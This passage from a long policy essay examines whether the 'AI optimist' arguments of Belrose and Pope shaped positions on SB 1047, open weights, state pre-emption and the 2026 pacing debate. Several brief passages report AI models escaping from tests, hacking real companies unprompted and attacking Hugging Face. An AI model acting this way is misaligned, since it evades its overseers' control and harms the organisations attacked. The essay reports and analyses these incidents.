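The prediction now looks wrong. The June version kept the $100 million minimum after 2027, and only the legislature could change it, so a university that spent less would never have been covered, however many operations it used. Figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan show that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations. At least until the state lowered it, the threshold would have missed some of the most capable models in the world without covering small labs.

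EleutherAI's own models were far too small for the bill to cover. It still had an interest in the bill because its researchers, like many others, depend on open models that richer organisations release. If liability discouraged those releases, EleutherAI would lose research material.

The letter's arguments do not depend on alignment being easy. Belrose worked at EleutherAI, but the letter does not necessarily represent the views of every employee. Mozilla later criticised the bill in several newspapers and issued another statement after it passed. EleutherAI, whose part in the campaign was to request amendments, did not join that statement.

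### EleutherAI on the EU AI Act and open weights

EleutherAI had made similar arguments before the AI optimists had a name. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. EleutherAI then published a response with Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and two other groups that promote open technology. Creative Commons' *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) dates the response to 26 July, more than seven weeks before Belrose's essay on pauses.

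Their complaint came from practical experience. EleutherAI had released Pythia, a family of small language models for studying how abilities develop during training, and had saved 154 snapshots of each model along the way. By its count, the project included over 5,000 variations and snapshots. Under the Parliament's text, each would count as a separate model and need its own testing, documentation and reporting, as a commercial product would. The text also required details of energy use that EleutherAI often could not supply, because it rented its chips and the owners kept some of that information secret.

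The six organisations made five recommendations in EleutherAI's copy of the joint paper. They asked for clearer definitions and confirmation that the Act's requirements would not apply to people who only share open components. They wanted the EU's planned AI Office to work with open-source developers, and a research exemption that allowed limited tests in real conditions. They also asked for lighter duties for some developers of "foundation models", the general-purpose models that others adapt.

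They accepted the need for regulation, writing that openness alone could not ensure good outcomes and that AI needs standards, oversight and clear liability for harm. EleutherAI said it agreed with much of the draft, especially its emphasis on documentation, and promised to follow the final law as well as it could and publish what compliance cost. It probably would not have offered legislators that information if it had wanted the law to fail.

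The paper weakens the idea that open-source campaigners got their arguments about safety research from Belrose. EleutherAI and its partners had already argued that open models let outsiders find faults that a company might miss or hide. One of their examples was Lensa, an app that turned people's photographs into illustrations and often sexualised the women in them. The image model behind it and the model's training data were both open, so a journalist could trace the problem to particular pictures in the data. This kind of evidence comes from examining how a system was made, while Belrose's claim is about what gradient descent can do.

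In early 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on whether to restrict models with open weights and received 362. EleutherAI argued that restrictions would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. EleutherAI said open models let the people who deploy AI control how it behaves, study its internal activity and check its training data for signs that it is unsuitable. They are also cheaper to run, and they help hospitals and public offices that cannot send private records to an outside company.

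EleutherAI's point about internal activity and the white-box argument both depend on access to a model's weights, but a person could accept either and reject the other. The white-box argument is about training rather than interpretability, and OpenAI can train a closed model as easily as EleutherAI can train an open one. EleutherAI's argument was about giving people outside the developer access to the weights.

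NTIA later named EleutherAI in its report on open weights as one of the developers that had released open-weight models. This shows that the agency knew of EleutherAI's work, but not whether EleutherAI's submission changed anyone's mind.

### The Alliance for the Future

The Alliance for the Future, a campaign group with much closer ties to e/acc, appeared in Washington in 2024. The machine-learning engineer and podcaster Brian Chau founded it to oppose what the group called "the escalating panic around AI". According to its *About Us*, its board consists of the computer scientist Perry Metzger, Askonas and Verdon. Metzger and Askonas are also on Chamber of Progress' list of experts, along with Pope. Neither Pope nor Belrose has a listed role at the Alliance.

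The manifesto that announced the Alliance for the Future quotes Marc Andreessen, the investor Peter Thiel and LeCun, but names neither Belrose nor Pope. It mainly argues that economic stagnation has harmed America and that AI can end that stagnation. It also warns that established companies will use regulation to shut out competitors, that the United States needs a strong private sector to defend itself, and that rules on AI will become a means of censorship. Belrose and Pope shared the worries about censorship and concentrated power, but the Alliance could easily have taken those from Andreessen.

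The Alliance and the optimists also treat misuse differently. The Alliance wants governments to punish people who use AI to commit fraud or theft and leave the technology alone, as they do with cars and email. That works well for crimes that courts can deal with afterwards, but much less well for an attack that kills thousands of people, because punishing the attacker doesn't undo the damage. SB 1047 was concerned with harm on that scale. The optimists' technical case doesn't address such attacks, since it was about AI that disobeys people.

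Two of the Alliance for the Future's arguments come closer to Belrose's. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing*, an article on the Alliance's research page, disputes the idea that AI which helps to build better AI could produce almost unlimited improvement within weeks. Belrose also believed progress would be gradual, but used this to argue that a pause would be dangerous, while the Alliance uses it to reject a reason for fearing AI at all. Diminishing returns were also a standard finding of research on how language models improve with size, so the Alliance could have learned about them without the optimists.

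The other shared argument is about analogies. In *The Threat of AI Regulation with Brian Chau*, a podcast from the think tank CSPI, Chau explained why he wasn't worried about alignment and accused pessimists of using flawed analogies and knowing little about the technology. Pope had criticized one such analogy, between AI training and human evolution, in some detail. Chau may well have known that work, since Pope was by then one of the analogy's best-known critics, but general complaints about analogies are too common to show that he did.

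The word "optimism" is even weaker evidence. Upstream's *Brian Chau on Spreading Informed AI Optimism* (2024), another podcast, describes Chau's lobbying as trying to influence policy through "informed AI optimism". The episode came out five months after the AI Optimism site appeared, but also six months after Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

The Alliance campaigned hard against SB 1047, sometimes inaccurately. It told supporters that the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" and could jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research", claims that Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau* calls false. The talk of jail had a small basis, because an early draft required developers to certify their models under penalty of perjury, which can lead to four years in prison in California. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement under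 oath, not doing research. The Division was to receive reports, set standards and advise the Attorney General, who would enforce the law.

In March 2025, Alliance for the Future sent the Trump administration recommendations for its national AI plan. Its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) argues that most safety claims lack real evidence and that much of the research behind them consists of "rigged experiments". The group asks the government to encourage open models, stay out of AI treaties and override state laws on AI.

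Belrose had also doubted that an AI treaty would work, but for safety reasons, whereas the Alliance mainly feared that treaties would slow American companies down. The Alliance's attack on safety research is even further from the position of the optimists, who did such research themselves and wanted to protect it from a pause. The charge that experiments were rigged is also harder to defend after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which no researcher had planned.

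### Investors and the campaign against state laws

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Andreessen co-founded, had money at stake in many of these decisions. In its comment to NTIA, as the Open Source Initiative summarises it, the firm warned against broad claims that open models are riskier than closed ones, especially claims from AI companies that want protection from competition. It also argued that open models reduce barriers to entry and benefit from many people's expertise. Two of its partners and the technology chief of its cryptocurrency arm signed the open letter against SB 1047.

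These arguments are about competition and innovation. Pope would have agreed that rules can entrench a few large firms, but that is an old objection to regulating any industry. An investor in start-ups has an obvious reason to raise it, even with no view on gradient descent. The same is true of R Street, which asked NTIA to avoid arbitrary limits on open models because the United States could lose its competitive advantage.

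By 2025, opponents of state AI laws were increasingly asking Congress to override those laws (pre-emption). The question had already come up over SB 1047. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) describes that bill as the start of a wider argument about innovation, safety and the role of government, particularly below the national level. In its June 2024 letter, the coalition had complained that the bill would make California an outlier.

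The Alliance for the Future joined a later coalition, led by the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, that asked Congress to temporarily override certain state laws. The Alliance explained that states were passing overlapping and sometimes conflicting rules for systems that operate across their borders. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, supports a White House pre-emption proposal on similar grounds, arguing that one badly designed state law could hold back development across the country.

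Someone could accept this argument, think alignment is hard, and ask for a single strict federal law, while someone who thinks alignment is easy could still prefer fifty state laws, perhaps because no single regulator would then have much power. Belrose's and Pope's 2023 essays were mainly about whether governments should halt or restrict AI development, not which level of government should decide, so they contain little that pre-emption campaigners could use. Belrose and Pope share the campaigners' suspicion of restrictive rules, but the campaigners had many other sources for it.

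## What governments decided about frontier AI and the reasons they gave

Officials usually explain their decisions in writing, so it is easier to look for the optimists' arguments in government than in a campaign. The most distinctive of those arguments are easy control, the feedback loop and the hardware overhang, and an official who relied on one of them might have got it from Belrose or Pope. Worries about China, cost or weak evidence were too common to be strong evidence of the optimists' influence. Official texts show which reasons officials were willing to defend in public, but a politician can leave out an embarrassing one, such as pressure from a local industry.

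### The Senate hearing of April 2023

On 19 April 2023, four weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity heard testimony on military uses of AI from Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir; and Josh Lospinoso of the defence cybersecurity company Shift5.

Senator Mike Rounds brought up the letter at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He thought the greater risk was to pause "while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". He asked whether other countries might stop too, and what would happen if they didn't.

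Matheny thought it would be "close to impossible" to arrange an international pause that anyone could verify. Lospinoso expected America's adversaries to keep developing AI during a pause, so the United States would lose its influence over the ethics of AI as well as its military advantage. Sankar asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days", apart from America having ceded the advantage. He added that China required generative models to display socialist characteristics, and worried that such models might become the world's standard.

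Belrose made much the same objection in September, nearly five months later, so the witnesses can't have taken it from Belrose's essay. Belrose feared that AI work would move to people who cared less about safety, while Rounds and the witnesses mostly feared that the United States would fall behind. In their exchange about the pause, nobody argued that AI was easy to control or mentioned an overhang. Matheny's doubt that the United States could use a pause effectively sounds a little like Belrose's worry about research, but Matheny was talking about whether democracies could use the time to set norms.

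Still, the witnesses did not oppose regulation. Matheny wanted a licensing system and government power to forbid companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. His position on open weights went well beyond SB 1047, the California bill that EleutherAI later asked legislators to soften. He also proposed that companies report large training runs, that cloud providers check their customers before large models are trained on their computers, and that exported chips include controls that could slow them remotely. Sankar said he would welcome regulation too. The chairman, Joe Manchin, asked all three witnesses for ideas that could go into legislation, ideally within 30 to 60 days.

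Fox News reported that Washington had largely ignored the idea of a pause, for many of the reasons the witnesses gave, and that the senators were more interested in regulation. The main American argument against a pause was therefore established in Congress before the optimists published their own arguments.

Matheny also told the senators he thought the strongest argument for a pause was that American labs needed time to improve their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it delayed its pretraining run in November 2026.

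### The 2024 report on open weights

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to consider the risks and benefits of powerful models with open weights. In July 2024, the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which recommended that the government monitor these models but not restrict them for the time being. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

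NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies. For example, an open model adds little risk if it gives someone the same dangerous instructions as a search engine. NTIA also listed benefits of open models, including wider participation in AI research, less control of the market by a few large developers, and the ability to use a model without sending private data to another company.

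Pope would have agreed about the few large developers, but NTIA did not assume that AI is easy to control. Its definition, taken from Biden's order, covers models that could evade human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". NTIA also acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that the developer cannot take the model back. Its main reason for not restricting open weights was lack of evidence, and an official could accept that reason whatever they thought about alignment.

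EleutherAI had a limited connection to the decision. NTIA names it among the developers of open models. NTIA also says it relied heavily on public comments, and EleutherAI's was one of 332 by NTIA's count (the Open Source Initiative counted slightly more). EleutherAI's comment did not depend on the white-box argument.

NTIA recognized a problem with its own approach, since evidence of a danger might appear only after somebody had built or released a model that posed it. It therefore suggested measuring how long open models take to match the best closed ones. If open models are nine months behind, officials have about nine months' warning after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model. The plan works only if they act in that time and have authority over whoever releases the open model. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so an American restriction would not have stopped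 their release.

### Lofgren's objections to SB 1047

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was one of the first politicians to use NTIA's conclusion against a bill. In a letter of 7 August to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, she objected that the bill concentrated on hypothetical risks and said that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). The bill would have made developers follow guidance that a federal standards agency had not yet written, and developers had no standard test for determining with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm.

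Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models if they were liable for what other people did with them. She also thought a mandatory kill switch would discourage entrepreneurs from building products on someone else's model, although the June text required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. Finally, she warned that companies might hurt California's economy by incorporating elsewhere or withholding models from the state, as Meta had recently withheld some from Europe.

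She did support the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for public computing. She cited a paper on the societal impact of open models for her claim that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Her other footnotes cite NTIA, an article from Google and a news story, and she cites neither Belrose nor Pope.

Twelve days later, Lofgren and another California Democrat, Anna Eshoo, asked the speaker of the state Assembly not to pass the amended bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) call AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". The optimists hold nearly the opposite view, but they also oppose strict rules. If nobody knows how to test whether a model is safe, a law that requires such tests may achieve little. Wiener's side could use the same premise to argue for more caution, since a developer who can't test a model's safety can't show that it is harmless.

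They added reasons of their own. They argued that California could not stop someone in another state from putting a model online, so it would be better to control the physical materials needed for chemical or biological weapons. They said that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries, and that the United States might lose its lead over China in AI if it damaged innovation. They also thought that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms might gain influence over the regulators and use it to protect themselves.

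In one footnote, Lofgren and Eshoo cited apparently the same re-analysis of "emergent" abilities that Belrose had used to argue that AI progress is gradual. They cited it to show that experts disagreed. The re-analysis was widely read, and the two members of Congress used it for a different purpose, so they and Belrose most likely found it independently. For the claim that openness helps safety, they cited a joint statement hosted by Mozilla, which had worked with EleutherAI on SB 1047. Their evidence came from the open-source movement and academic research, and there is no sign that they used the AI Optimism site.

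### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to a large model doing something trivial but not to a small one making important decisions with sensitive data.

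Belrose had also warned that developers could evade a definition based on size, but Newsom did not mention evasion. His objection would support a broader law at least as well as a weaker one. It has proved fairly accurate, since the bill's threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Newsom's other reasons were the need for evidence and the value of innovation. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He did not mention feedback loops or overhangs in the message, or claim that AI is easy to control.

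Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, is more likely than Belrose or Pope to have influenced Newsom, if any single critic of the bill did. She had argued in an August article that SB 1047 would hurt universities and open-source developers. On the day of the veto, the Office of the Governor of California published *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), which lists Li first among three experts who would help the state develop its own guardrails. Her selection shows that Newsom trusted her, but not that her article changed his mind.

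Lofgren praised the veto, saying that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and come from the federal government (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations" (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

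A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Like the earlier bill, it uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Newsom probably objected to the earlier threshold because of the duties and liability that came with it, though he may have changed his mind about thresholds.

### The turn against regulation in 2025

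The change of president affected federal policy more than any argument about alignment did. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he issued a new order that made American dominance in AI the goal, for the sake of prosperity and national security. In it he also objected to AI with "engineered social agendas".

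In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry. When a large company asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Pope had also worried about rules that favour large firms, but so had Andreessen and, earlier, many economists.

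The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended research on interpretability and control because people still understood the inner workings of frontier models poorly. That assessment conflicts with an argument Vance did not make, that safety was a minor problem because developers can shape a model's aims directly. The plan also encouraged open weights, mainly because open American models could help businesses and researchers and increase the country's influence abroad.

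Republicans in Congress meanwhile tried to impose a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Senate draft was meant to avoid a patchwork of local rules, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that AI was improving too quickly for a ten-year ban, which might leave regulators with no oversight at all. He wanted a national transparency standard instead. The House had passed a version of the ban, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

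Trump then used his executive power, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. He argued that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups, and hold the country back in its race with its adversaries. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department later joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The government says it wants a single federal framework that overrides state laws and reduces the cost of compliance, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

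States passed frontier laws anyway. By September 2026, the legislators behind three of these laws had written the labs a joint letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They called recent cases of AI agents hacking real companies "a warning shot" and asked the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe.

### Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

The federal government partly reversed course in 2026, after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) connects it to reports that frontier models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The reason given in the order, as quoted in Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, is that advanced AI makes the nation stronger but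 creates "new national security considerations".

Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of a model's hacking abilities and decide what score makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with selected partners. Fenwick points out that the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so a general release could be delayed for longer.

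All of this is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order as ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Matheny had asked senators for a licensing system three years earlier, and the government was still unwilling to create one even after deciding that the danger was real.

Industry pressure seems to have affected the text. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that he postponed it after calls from technology leaders, including David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's senior AI adviser until March and still chaired a presidential council on science and technology. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues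 Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to concern that the earlier version would make American AI less competitive.

The reversal came from fear of misuse, which the optimists' technical case did not cover. A government could accept everything Belrose and Pope wrote about gradient descent and still want to test models for hacking ability. The order meets part of Pope's standard for good regulation, because it applies to one narrow danger that officials can measure. But outsiders can't check a classified test, and officials help choose which partners get a model early. Pope had wanted to prevent lasting gaps between the AI available to the public and the AI available to security services. A 30-day gap is short, though it could matter a great deal if models improve quickly.

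Amodei thought the order should go further. He proposed mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

### The employees' letter and Sanders's call for a pause

On 28 July, 1,134 people who worked at AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help develop tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They wanted a way to verify a pause before one began, which partly answers Matheny's objection that a pause would be unverifiable. The 2023 letter had demanded an immediate halt without saying how anyone would verify it.

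Senator Bernie Sanders wanted an immediate AI pause. In a letter to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, he cited incidents in which AI models had escaped from tests, and a Stanford team's use of AI to help create new viruses. On 13 August, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a reply, *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026), which argues that most of these examples give no reason to pause.

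In the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, testers had accidentally given the models internet access, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Londoño therefore blames human error. The reply concedes that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was a stronger case of lost control, but says both companies learned from it how to build better defences and test environments. It adds that a pause would take the strongest models away from people who defend computer systems and let attackers catch up. The viruses infect bacteria and could help treat infections that resist antibiotics.

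The argument about learning from the Hugging Face attack is closer to Belrose's feedback loop than anything in the earlier government documents. Londoño wants developers to keep building strong models, observe how they fail and correct the faults. But Londoño draws a lesson about test environments and cyber defence rather than alignment. The reply does not mention the optimists, and engineers learned from accidents long before Belrose wrote about AI.

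Human error also can't be separated so quickly from the model's behaviour. A good safety margin must allow for testers' mistakes, and OpenAI's own investigation found that training had probably contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Engineers could study that attack and repair their test environments during a pause, since they already had the model. The point about defenders is better, because law-abiding companies would lose some of their advantage over attackers if only they stopped. But Londoño also says attackers can make up for a weaker model with more people, so defenders would need to keep a large lead, which open models reduce.

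Both sides can cite the viruses as evidence. These viruses are useful, as Londoño says, but Sanders could reply that he was concerned about the ability to design viruses, which someone else might use for a worse purpose. He followed his letter in September with the bill he announced with Representative Greg Casar.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

The heads of the leading labs began to support slower progress on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He had already been accused of regulatory capture, in which a company gets rules written for its own benefit. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed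 a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Sacks told the labs to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wrote that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He opposed an antitrust exemption, which he said would let the labs "form a cartel", and any approval process that would replace product liability. He thought liability and pressure from customers already gave companies enough reason to be careful. He told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

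One lab can slow down without anyone's permission, but it would lose ground to the others. If the labs agreed on a common pace to avoid this, they could look like the cartel that Sacks objects to. A law that applied to all of them would solve the problem, but he opposed that too. Liability is a serious alternative for ordinary harm, and Barnett had favoured compulsory insurance in 2023. But liability is much weaker against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible, because the company would lose no more from a trillion dollars of damage than from damage just large enough to bankrupt it.

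On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which supported placing outside evaluators inside companies. On 30 November Amodei set out a five-part plan for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of frontier development. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that only a law could ensure every company complied.

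OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for shared limits the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argued that big labs could easily absorb the fixed cost of compliance, especially if they sold a single family of models, while the many companies that make small custom models could not. If an assessment cost $5 million and the law treated each adapted model separately, a lab with one model would pay $5 million, but a firm that adapts 200 models for its clients would pay $1 billion.

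Whether that would happen depends on which models a law covers. In October, Sacks had criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, because it would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models and eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He had a good point about the threshold, which is about half the computing power GPT-4 needed. On the figures Barnett used in 2023, that much cost about $10 million then and would cost a little over $4 million by late 2026, which many start-ups can afford. Legislators could solve this by raising the threshold or adding a minimum cost, as SB 1047 did. But Newsom vetoed that bill partly because it left out small models, so legislators can expect complaints whether or not they cover small models.

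The accusation of regulatory capture also applies poorly to the speed limit, because the limit would mostly constrain labs whose models are good enough to help build better ones. Labs behind them could use the time to catch up. Pope argued in 2023 that a pause affecting all the leading labs equally would probably spread power more widely.

Critics who wanted strict regulation also distrusted the labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump was foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules either. Distrust of the labs can therefore lead people to favor either less regulation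 or stricter rules written by someone else.

By early December, Congress had passed no law in response to the labs' appeals.

### How the case against slowing down changed after 2023

China was the main reason given against a pause in April 2023, and it still mattered in 2026, when worries about competitiveness helped to weaken the June order. Amodei also rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to keep export controls while seeking safety agreements with Beijing. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline falls far short of a verified pause, but it is more cooperation than the witnesses in 2023 seemed to expect.

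Other reasons became more prominent as the proposals changed. A six-month halt would have imposed no audits or paperwork, so the Senate witnesses had no reason to discuss compliance costs. By 2026 the labs were asking for permanent rules, and Sacks focused on who could afford them. Matheny had thought that weak security at the labs was the best argument for a pause, but Londoño later argued against one on the grounds that strong cyber defences were needed.

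The demand for evidence also became harder to defend. In 2024, Lofgren could describe the worst risks as hypothetical, and NTIA could reasonably say that it did not know enough. Two years later, models had attacked real companies without anyone telling them to. Opponents of a pause had to explain why those incidents did not justify one, as Londoño did, or argue that the labs should handle the problem themselves. None of the incidents had caused mass casualties, so Lofgren's doubts about that danger were still reasonable.

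The people asking for restraint had changed too. In 2023 most of them were outside the leading labs, and Rounds could treat a pause as something imposed on American industry. By late 2026 the industry's own leaders wanted a slower pace. Like the optimists, Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, but he says this depends on careful choices by developers and governments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without trying to argue for it, that AI will go well if everyone does their job. Belrose and Pope did offer an argument, but they used it to conclude that slowing down was unnecessary.
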